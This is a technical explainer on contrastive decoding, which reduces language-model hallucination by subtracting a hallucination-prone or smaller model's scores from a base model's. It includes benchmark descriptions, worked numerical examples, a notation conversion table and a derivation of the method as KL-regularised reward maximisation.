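# Reducing hallucination in language models by contrasting a base model with a hallucination-prone or specialised model

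## How a language model chooses words, and how hallucination is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its writing can be fluent but false, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One family of remedies, called contrastive decoding, leaves the model unchanged and alters only how each piece is chosen. Both the original model and a second model that hallucinates more score the possible next pieces, and the method subtracts the second model's scores from the first's before choosing. Some versions also add scores from a model specialised for factual text. Whether contrastive decoding can work depends on how models choose words and why some of those words are wrong.

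### From scores to words

The pieces are called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary is fixed: about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models. At each step the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and multiplies that list with a stored list for every token. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

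p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for the capital of Washington state answered "Seattle" while giving a high score to the correct answer, "Olympia". The numbers below are invented for illustration and use a vocabulary of only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
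|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 5.0 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Olympia | 4.5 | 0.37 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Spokane | 2.0 | 0.03 | −3.50 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. The difference between two tokens is the same in log-probability as in logit (0.5 for Seattle and Olympia), so methods that work with differences can use either. Log-probabilities also make longer answers easy to score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

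Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it produces "Seattle" every time. Sampling draws each token according to its probability, so it would produce "Olympia" 37 per cent of the time. Temperature divides all the logits before softmax, and a value below 1 concentrates probability on the leading token while a value above 1 spreads it out. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists high temperature among the causes of false text. In the last column, for example, it raises Spokane's probability from 3 to 11 per cent. But a low temperature only makes "Seattle" more probable, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the candidates.

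To change the order, a method has to move the logits relative to one another. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, define the selection margin as the logit of the right token minus the logit of its highest-scoring alternative. In the example the margin is −0.5, so any procedure that raises "Olympia" by more than half a point relative to "Seattle" will change the greedy choice to "Olympia". Subtracting a second model's scores is one way to do this.

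### Factuality and faithfulness

The word "hallucination" covers two different failures. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a source that the user supplies, such as a document or an image. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate both. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone fails on factuality. A model that summarises a passage placing the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and writes "mountain ranges" instead, fails on faithfulness. (Their own category of faithfulness is wider and takes in ignored instructions and faulty logic.)

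A statement can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which claims that water has a smell. A summary stating that water is odourless would be true but unfaithful to the passage. A method that improves faithfulness may therefore not improve factual accuracy, or vice versa. Most vision-language work measures faithfulness to an image, so its results may not carry over to factual accuracy in text.

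*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the term "hallucination" for confident errors and counting expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", separately. In its audit of papers from five major conferences, only 35 per cent defined hallucination that way. The choice of definition affects results, because a method can reduce false statements simply by making the model decline to answer more often.

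### Why training leaves probability on false text

A model learns its probabilities in pretraining, when an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to give the actual next token in a huge body of text as much probability as possible. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this objective rewards plausible continuations rather than true ones. For example, text that asks for a birthday usually continues with a date, so a model that hasn't learned the right date will still give dates a high probability.

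It is tempting to blame falsehoods in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that errors arise even if there are none. Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Take all plausible strings and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now use the model as a classifier, labelling a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test this classifier on a half-and-half mix of valid training text and randomly chosen errors. The model's own error rate when it writes then satisfies

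error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total probability of those strings in the real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can work out a date that is absent from the training data, and the misclassification rate stays high. Because both terms are small, a high misclassification rate means the model must make errors. If 20 per cent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

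The inequality also covers errors that arise because a model captures a learnable pattern badly, while the rule about facts seen once applies only to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly, such as references to well-known books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Errors of those kinds need an explanation other than rarity, such as limited capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) shows that a model with too little memory will accept many false statements when true facts are sparse among plausible statements.

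Popular misconceptions cause errors in a different way. The training text itself contains the false answer, often many times, so better training makes the model more likely to repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call these answers imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

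Later training reduces these errors but does not remove them all, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

### Missing facts and misranked facts

A birthday that never appeared in the training data is missing from the model. "Olympia" in the example above is present but misranked, because the model gives it substantial probability but gives something else more. Reranking tokens can repair a misranked fact, but it can supply a missing one only by luck, because rearranging the scores adds no information about the right date. For missing facts, the model needs an outside source or further training, or it should say that it doesn't know.

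Tao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from the DBpedia database. The right answer was the model's top-ranked token 17.2 per cent of the time and among its top five tokens 57.9 per cent of the time. The gap between these figures probably overstates how often the model misranks facts, since any token sharing three consecutive characters with the answer counted as correct.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a stricter procedure on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse (asking for the subject instead of the object). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they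 failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. So when large models get reasonably documented facts wrong, they seem to fail more often at recalling the fact than at storing it. However, a fact the model can't recall is not always its second most likely answer, and the four-question standard is demanding.

Other evidence suggests that the distinction predicts which errors a change at generation time can fix. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model had answered the same question correctly in all six earlier attempts or in none. They then shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5 to 7 per cent of the rest. Kim and colleagues rephrased each question and varied the decoding settings, and treated the knowledge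 as accessible if any variant produced the right answer. They note that trying more rephrasings can only move errors from inaccessible to accessible, so any count of missing facts is an upper limit.

Reranking has limits even when the model holds the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on models' internal states to judge candidate answers. On 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples. A method that reorders the most likely tokens is unlikely to recover such an answer.

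The other limit is that correcting the first token often doesn't correct the full answer, so a decoding method has to get the later tokens right too. Ruscio and Thompson studied cases where eight models had failed. They raised the correct first token's support to the level typical of each model's successes, which requires knowing the answer in advance. The correct first token then ranked first in 83 to 92 per cent of cases, but the full answer was correct in only about 30 to 38 per cent.

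### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as pairs of instructions and good responses. Depending on the texts, it can push the model towards factual or false answers.

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly. LoRA is therefore an efficient way to obtain a second model that differs from the first only in what it learned from the new texts.

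### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions in 38 categories, written by Lin and colleagues to provoke imitative falsehoods. Researchers use it in two ways. In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. It assigns a probability to each of several true and false reference answers, and three scores summarise the outcome:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best true answer gets a higher probability than every false answer.
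- MC2 is the probability of all true answers together, divided by the probability of all reference answers, true and false. This is the multiple-choice score in the original paper.
- MC3 is the share of true answers that each beat every false answer, averaged over questions.

Suppose the best true answer has probability 0.04, another true answer 0.01, and two false answers 0.03 and 0.02. Then MC1 is 1, MC2 is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, and MC3 is 0.5, because one of the two true answers is more probable than both false ones. MC2 can rise even if the order of the answers stays the same. None of the three scores measures what the model would write when generating its own answer.

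In the free-answer version, the model writes a response, and a human or a fine-tuned judge model marks whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100 per cent for truthfulness. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative is therefore the more useful measure. In the original tests, the best model was truthful on 58 per cent of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21 per cent. A human with internet access scored 94 and 87 per cent on the same measures. The questions concentrate on misconceptions, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is accurate about obscure names and dates.

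### FActScore

For longer text, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asks a model for short biographies and breaks each one into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A person or an automated checker then looks for support for each fact in Wikipedia. A biography's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported, and the model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

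Papers should report the share of prompts answered next to the FActScore, because a model can raise its score by declining hard prompts. In the original human evaluation, InstructGPT answered 99.5 per cent of prompts and scored 42.5 per cent, while ChatGPT answered 85.8 per cent and scored 58.3 per cent. Part of that difference may come from ChatGPT declining the hard cases. FActScore measures precision and doesn't penalise a biography for leaving facts out, so a model can also raise its score by writing fewer and safer facts. A true statement can count as an error if Wikipedia omits it.

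### POPE and CHAIR

POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), tests whether models that take images as input can tell which objects are in a picture. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is in the image, and half name one that is absent. The test picks absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from objects common in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The third setting, called "adversarial", is usually the hardest, because a model can answer yes based on the usual pairing instead of the image. POPE reports accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) and the share of yes answers. The share is needed because a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 67 per cent, despite an accuracy of only 50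 per cent. POPE doesn't test the colour, position or number of objects, and one-word answers reveal little about errors in a long description.

CHAIR measures how often image captions mention objects that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines two versions, and lower is better for both. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIRs is the share of sentences with at least one hallucinated object (later work often counts whole captions). If a caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and only the bench is missing from the image, its CHAIRi is one third. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that CHAIR relies on a fixed list of object categories, so it does not count invented objects outside the list. Short captions also score well because they offer fewer chances to be wrong. For that reason, *Exploring Causes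 and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, which is the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

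## The subtraction formula and the rule that keeps it plausible

Contrastive decoding reorders the candidate tokens by adding a correction to each of the base model's logits. To compute the correction, it subtracts a hallucination-prone model's logit for the same token from the base model's logit and multiplies the difference by a weight. This lowers the logits of tokens that the hallucination-prone model scores higher than the base model does, and raises the logits of those it scores lower.

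### One decoding step

Write b for the base model's logit for some token and h for the hallucination-prone model's logit for the same token. The combined score is

score = b + λ × (b − h) = (1 + λ) × b − λ × h

The weight λ is the contrast strength, and λ = 0 gives back the base model. One step of decoding goes as follows:

1. Both models read the same prefix (the prompt plus the answer so far), and each produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
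2. The program discards every token whose base-model probability is less than α times the probability of the base model's top token. This rule is the plausibility constraint, and a common setting is α = 0.1.
3. The program computes the combined score for each remaining token.
4. Softmax over the remaining tokens turns these scores into probabilities.
5. The program takes the most probable token or samples one.
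6. It appends that token to the prefix of both models and starts again, until the chosen token is the one that marks the end of the text.

The hallucination-prone model only scores continuations of text that the combined model has chosen, and it may rarely produce such text on its own.

If the base model gives a token probability p and the hallucination-prone model gives it probability q, the token's new probability is proportional to p × (p/q)^λ. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe this as adjusting the base model's probability by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The weights 1 + λ and −λ add up to one, so if the two models assign identical probabilities, the base model's distribution is unchanged.

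### Why logits and log-probabilities give the same result

Some implementations subtract logits and others subtract log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log p = b − log N, where N is the sum of exp(b) over the whole vocabulary. Substituting this for both models gives

(1 + λ) log p − λ log q = (1 + λ) b − λ h − C

where C = (1 + λ) log N(base) − λ log N(hallucination-prone). C contains no reference to any particular token. Subtracting it from every score divides every exponential in softmax by the same number, and that number cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities are identical, so the two kinds of implementation choose the same tokens.

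The plausibility constraint can also be written in terms of logits. A token has at least α times the top token's probability exactly when its logit is at least the top logit plus log α. For α = 0.1, log α is about −2.3, so the rule keeps every token whose logit is within 2.3 of the top logit.

The equivalence holds within one step. C changes with the prefix, so it no longer cancels when a program compares whole answers by summing their token scores, for example when scoring the reference answers in TruthfulQA. Sums of raw logits can then rank the answers differently from sums of log-probabilities, and log-probabilities are the safer choice.

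### What the method requires

Both models must have the same vocabulary, because the subtraction pairs their scores token by token. If one model stores "Olympia" as a single token and the other splits it in two, there is no matching score to subtract. Models from the same family usually meet this condition. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) describes a related method, which adds the difference between two small models' logits to the logits of a large one. This method requires a shared vocabulary but not a shared family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the vocabulary requirement by making models produce text byte by byte, which gives models with different tokens a common set of units.

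The program also needs the models' scores, which rules out services that return only text. The standard assumption is that the program can access the logits for the entire vocabulary, although *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* includes an experiment on GPT-3.5 with only the top five. The plausibility constraint suggests why a short list can be enough. If the fifth token falls below the threshold, the list contains every token that could be chosen, and the program needs the second model's scores only for those tokens.

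### The original method: a large model minus a small one

The first version of the method, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model, the "amateur", from those of a large one, the "expert". The amateur was not trained to hallucinate. The aim was to make long passages less repetitive and less likely to wander off the subject, and small models have these faults more often than large ones. *Contrastive Decoding* paired OPT-13B, with 13 billion weights, with OPT-125M, with 125 million, and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. In one example, the large model put a lot of probability on repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". Subtraction gave a much higher score to "1961", a correct continuation to which the large model gave a probability of only 0.1.

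Li and colleagues found that the bare difference fails in two ways. First, it can give nonsense a high score. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both probabilities were negligible, but the large model's was tens of thousands of times higher, so "NetMessage" had the largest difference of all.

Subtraction also fails on easy choices, because small models get much of grammar and common sense right and subtracting their scores penalises all of it. For example, the two models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference between their scores was almost zero and bad continuations scored higher.

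The plausibility constraint deals with both. "NetMessage" falls far below a tenth of the top token's probability, so the rule discards it. After "unic", the threshold is 0.099 and all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.01, so "orn" is the only token left and is chosen whatever its difference. With α = 0.1, the contrast can't change anything once the base model's top token has a probability above 1/(1 + α), or about 0.91. This protects confident correct answers, but also confident errors, so subtraction can correct a false token only if the base model gives it a probability no higher than that.

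Li and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories and let them continue for 256 tokens. Human raters preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens. The evaluation covered fluency, coherence and variety of wording but not whether the statements were true, so it is at best indirect evidence about hallucination.

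### The reformulation with an adjustable strength

Li and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, so their score was log p − log q. O'Brien and Lewis added the adjustable strength and the leading 1 + λ after finding that equal weights gave worse results than a smaller weight on the amateur. The leading factor lets λ set how much the amateur counts, separately from an ordinary temperature, which is applied afterwards and sets how random the sampling is. The formula matches that of DExperts, an earlier method with three models, when the base model is also used as the expert.

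Their main interest was reasoning. With LLaMA-65B as the base model and a 1.5-billion-weight model as the amateur, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 51.0 to 57.7 per cent at the best strength they tried. Factual recall got worse. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 57.8 per cent on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

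The TriviaQA scores understate the accuracy of both methods because the official answer lists are incomplete. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method and judged about half of them correct. Correcting for this raised the estimates to 85.8 per cent without the contrast and 83.7 per cent with it, so the loss of about two points remained. Subtracting a smaller model is evidently not equivalent to subtracting a more hallucination-prone one.

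### A worked example

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, replaced the small model with a copy of the original model that they had fine-tuned to hallucinate. They call this induce-then-contrast decoding. Their example is the question of how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award. The right answer is one. The probabilities below are invented, and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

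| Token | Base model (p) | Hallucination-prone model (q) | Ratio p/q | Ratio only, no constraint | Ratio only, α = 0.1 | λ = 1, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| One (true) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 0.026 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Three | 0.119 | 0.14999 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Banana | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.960 | removed | removed |

The last three columns show renormalised probabilities. Greedy decoding from the base model produces "Two", which is false. The ratio alone produces "Banana" because 0.001 is a hundred times 0.00001, although both are tiny. "NetMessage" was favoured for the same reason.

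With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048. This removes "Banana" and keeps the other three tokens, of which "One" has the highest probability, 0.64. The ratio still puts "Three" slightly above "Two", even though the base model gives "Two" four times the probability, because the ratio measures only how much the models disagree and discards the base model's own ranking.

The formula with λ = 1 restores that ranking. Each token's score is its base probability times its ratio. The scores are 0.40 × 2.67 = 1.07 for "One", 0.48 × 0.69 = 0.33 for "Two" and 0.119 × 0.79 = 0.09 for "Three". Dividing by their sum, 1.49, gives "One" a probability of 0.72 and "Three" only 0.06.

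A finite λ also reduces the risk of choosing "Banana", but doesn't eliminate it. Without the constraint, λ = 1 would give "Banana" a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.001 in the base model. Greedy decoding would still choose "One", but sampling would produce "Banana" about once in 16 tries. With λ above about 1.65, greedy decoding would choose "Banana" as well.

How strong does the contrast have to be to correct the answer? Only the selection margin between "One" and "Two" matters here. In log-probabilities, the base model's margin is log 0.40 − log 0.48 = −0.18 and the hallucination-prone model's is log 0.15 − log 0.70 = −1.54. The formula combines margins in the same way as scores:

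new margin = (1 + λ) × (−0.18) − λ × (−1.54) = −0.18 + 1.36λ

This crosses zero at λ = 0.18/1.36, or about 0.13, and the answer changes from "Two" to "One" as λ rises past that value. A weak contrast is enough because the base model was nearly right.

Both models rank "Two" first, but the subtraction still recovers the true answer because the hallucination-prone model favours "Two" over "One" by a wider margin than the base model does. If the margins were equal, no value of λ would change the choice between these tokens.

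### When the second model favours the true answer

If we swap the numbers for "One" and "Two" in both models, the base model gives "One" 0.48 and "Two" 0.40, so greedy decoding already picks the correct answer. The supposedly hallucination-prone model gives "One" 0.70 and "Two" 0.15, so on this question it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the base model does.

| Token | Base model | Second model | λ = 1, α = 0.1 |
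|---|---|---|---|
| One (true) | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Three | 0.119 | 0.14999 | 0.06 |
| Banana | 0.001 | 0.00001 | removed |

The arithmetic is the same as before, and at any λ above 0.13 it turns a correct answer into a false one. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because "Two" is a plausible answer. The formula moves the output away from any token to which the second model gives a higher probability than the base model does, whether or not that token is correct. This helps only if the second model is worse at the token in question.

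O'Brien and Lewis saw something like this. Subtracting a fully trained 7-billion-weight model from LLaMA-65B lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 51.0 to 49.9 per cent, whereas subtracting a version of the same model saved a tenth of the way through its training raised accuracy from 51.0 to 57.0 per cent. The finished model may have learned too many of the right steps, so that subtracting it penalised those along with the wrong ones. The experiment measured final answers in mathematics, not individual facts, so it can't confirm that this explanation holds for hallucination.

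### Converting between notations

Papers write the same formula with different letters. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, follow O'Brien and Lewis in using β for the strength and α for the plausibility threshold. *MACD* (2026), a method for models that take video as input, uses α for the strength and β for the threshold. The general definition in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, also uses α for the strength. A reader who copies "α = 0.1" from one of these papers into code based on another may set the wrong parameter.

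Induce-then-contrast decoding needs an actual conversion. Zhang and colleagues compute

F = β log p − log p′

where p′ is the probability under the hallucination-prone model. To compare this with the standard formula, take λ out as a common factor:

(1 + λ) log p − λ log p′ = λ × [((1 + λ)/λ) log p − log p′]

The part in square brackets is F with β = (1 + λ)/λ, so λ = 1/(β − 1). The factor λ in front does not change how the tokens rank, so greedy decoding gives the same text under both formulas. When sampling, the factor acts as a temperature. For example, β = 3 at temperature 1 gives the same distribution as λ = 0.5 at temperature 0.5. At β = 2 the factor is 1 and the two formulas are identical.

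| Source | Strength in the source's notation | Equivalent λ | Symbol for the plausibility threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | none (equal weights) | unlimited | α |
| O'Brien and Lewis; Shao and colleagues | β | β | α |
| *MACD* | α | α | β |
| *Beyond Tokens*, general definition | α | α | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | β = 3 | 0.5 | α |
| Zhang and colleagues | β = 2 | 1 | α |
| Zhang and colleagues | β = 1.5 | 2 | α |
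| Zhang and colleagues | β = 1 | unlimited | α |

In this notation a larger β means a weaker contrast, although the paper describes β as controlling the contrast's strength. As β falls towards 1, λ grows without limit, and at β = 1 only the ratio remains, as in the original method. The paper allows any positive β, but values below 1 correspond to no positive λ and would give the hallucination-prone model more weight than the base model.

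For the FActScore biographies, Zhang and colleagues set β = 2 and α = 0.1, which is equivalent to λ = 1 with the usual constraint. For TruthfulQA they set β = 1 and α = 0, which gives the bare ratio with no constraint. The bare ratio is less risky in the multiple-choice test than in free writing, because the model only scores the supplied answers and can't generate an implausible word. But the TruthfulQA scores don't show how the formula behaves at moderate strength.

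Their test of the original large-minus-small method used the same settings. Subtracting Llama 2 7B-Chat from the 13B version lowered MC1 from 37.75 to 28.15 per cent, and subtracting it from the 70B version lowered MC1 from 37.70 to 33.66 per cent. The 7B model alone scored 37.62 per cent, practically the same as the larger models, so the subtraction had no gap in truthfulness to exploit on this measure. MC3 rose in both cases, while MC2 rose only for the 70B model. The experiment tested only the bare ratio, so it can't show whether MC1 fell because the second model was a poor choice or because the contrast was too strong.

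### A constraint written with the wrong quantity

Zhang and colleagues describe the plausibility constraint in the usual way, as a comparison with a proportion of the maximum probability, but their equation uses logits. It keeps a token if its logit is at least α times the largest logit. The two rules differ because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which tokens the equation keeps.

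In the worked example, the base model's logit for "Banana" is 6.2 below its logit for "Two". If the threshold is the top logit multiplied by α = 0.1, whether "Banana" is kept depends on the absolute size of the logits, even though the probabilities stay the same. When the logit of "Two" is 20, "Banana" has 13.8 and the threshold is 2, so "Banana" is kept. When the logit of "Two" is 5, "Banana" has −1.2 and the threshold is 0.5, so "Banana" is removed. The correct logit rule adds log α to the top logit, which gives thresholds of 17.7 and 2.7 and removes "Banana" both times.

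Applying the printed equation to log-probabilities would be worse. Log-probabilities are negative, so a tenth of the largest one is greater than the largest one itself, and no token would pass. Setting α = 0 keeps every token in the probability version, but in the printed version it discards every token with a negative logit.

The equation may be a notation error, since the accompanying text describes the right rule. The text is therefore the better guide for reimplementing the method. Hugging Face hosts code with a correct version of the rule for DoLa, a related method that subtracts the scores of one of the model's own earlier layers. The code converts the logits to log-probabilities, adds log α to the largest, and always keeps at least one token.

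If a program divides the base model's logits by a temperature before applying the constraint, the same α removes a different set of tokens. At temperature 0.5, α = 0.1 has the effect of α = 0.32 on the original probabilities, so the constraint would remove "Three", which has a quarter of the probability of "Two" in the example. Applying the temperature after the subtraction avoids this.

Shao and colleagues replaced the constraint in their work on rewriting toxic text because they found that it suppressed too many informative tokens. Their version lowers the scores of only those tokens that the toxic model rates much higher than the base model does. In the Derrick Rose example, only "Two" and "Three" would be eligible for a penalty. "Banana" would need no special rule, because the method only lowers scores and so never promotes it directly. But the size of the penalty depends on the absolute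 value of the toxic model's raw logit, so adding a constant to that model's logits would change the result even though its probabilities stayed the same.

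## What the combined distribution optimises

The subtraction formula is the exact solution of an optimisation problem. Each token has a reward, and the formula gives the next-token distribution that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Writing the problem out shows that contrastive decoding doesn't always reward truth.

### Measuring the distance from the base model

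The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the base model gives a token probability p and a new distribution gives it probability m, the divergence is

D(m‖p) = sum of m × log(m/p) over all tokens

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the base model's is the average difference between a token's log-probability under the new distribution and under the base model, with tokens drawn from the new distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes very large if the new distribution gives substantial probability to tokens that have almost none under the base model.

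In the Derrick Rose example, after the plausibility constraint removes "Banana", the base model gives "Two" a probability of 0.48, "One" 0.40 and "Three" 0.12. Contrastive decoding with λ = 1 changes these to 0.22, 0.72 and 0.06, a divergence of about 0.20 from the base distribution. Moving all the probability to "One" would give a divergence of −log 0.40, or 0.92.

### From a reward to the subtraction formula

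Let r be the reward for a token and τ the price of divergence. The problem is to choose m so as to maximise

sum of m × r − τ × D(m‖p)

The solution takes four steps:

1. Put both terms under one sum: sum of m × [r − τ log(m/p)].
2. Since r equals τ log exp(r/τ), move it inside the logarithm: −τ × sum of m × log(m / (p × exp(r/τ))).
3. The products p × exp(r/τ) don't add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, m* = p × exp(r/τ) / Z.
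4. Substitute m* into the expression from step 2, which becomes τ log Z − τ × D(m‖m*).

The first term in step 4 doesn't depend on m. The second is zero when m equals m* and negative otherwise, so only m* maximises the objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and adds the corollary that any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly τ times its divergence from m*.

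Now let the reward be the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, r = log(t/q), where t comes from a truthful model and q from a hallucination-prone one. Then exp(r/τ) is (t/q)^(1/τ), and the solution is

m* ∝ p × (t/q)^(1/τ), or in log-probabilities, log p + (1/τ) × (log t − log q)

If the base model is also the truthful model, this becomes p × (p/q)^λ with λ = 1/τ, which is the subtraction formula. A strong contrast therefore corresponds to a small penalty on divergence from the base model. As τ grows, the solution approaches the base model, and as τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest ratio.

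Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, proved this equivalence for a contrast between two runs of one model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, showed that it survives the plausibility constraint, provided that p stands for the base model's probabilities renormalised over the tokens that remain. For the Derrick Rose question with τ = 1, the objective takes these values:

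| Distribution | Average reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| All probability on "One" | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Contrastive decoding, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Only sampling reproduces the optimal distribution. Greedy decoding here amounts to the second row.

### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

Rewards in language-model training usually come from human ratings or from a model that imitates them. Here two sets of probabilities imply the reward, so researchers call their log-ratio an implicit reward. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) points out that any fine-tuned model solves a penalised problem like the one above, however its developers trained it. If the base is the pretrained model, the reward is log(fine-tuned/pretrained) and τ = 1, then the solution is pretrained × (fine-tuned/pretrained),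 which is the fine-tuned model, as *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) shows. Direct preference optimisation uses the same identity to train weights. Every pair of models has an implicit reward, so the existence of one is not evidence that it measures anything useful.

The identity clarifies induce-then-contrast decoding. If fine-tuning a copy to hallucinate multiplies each base probability p by exp(s), up to normalisation, then s is the implicit reward for hallucinating, and subtracting the copy gives p × exp(−λs). The subtraction acts like fine-tuning the base model on the opposite reward, at a strength λ that the user can adjust afterwards. It also reverses everything else the copy learned, including its format and tone.

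### What the reward picks up besides truth

In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the same arithmetic to reward emotional writing instead of truthfulness. They ran one model with the prompt "You are an emotional AI assistant" and again without the word "emotional", and used the log-ratio of the two runs' probabilities as the reward. What the log-ratio rewards depends only on how the two runs differ.

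The method Yamaguchi tested compares the model's scores with and without its written reasoning, so it implicitly rewards answers that follow the reasoning. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 94.9 to 95.8 per cent when the reasoning was correct. When Yamaguchi substituted reasoning from a different problem, the method lowered accuracy from 43.4 to 27.8 per cent. In both cases the model followed the supplied reasoning more closely, which is what the method rewards.

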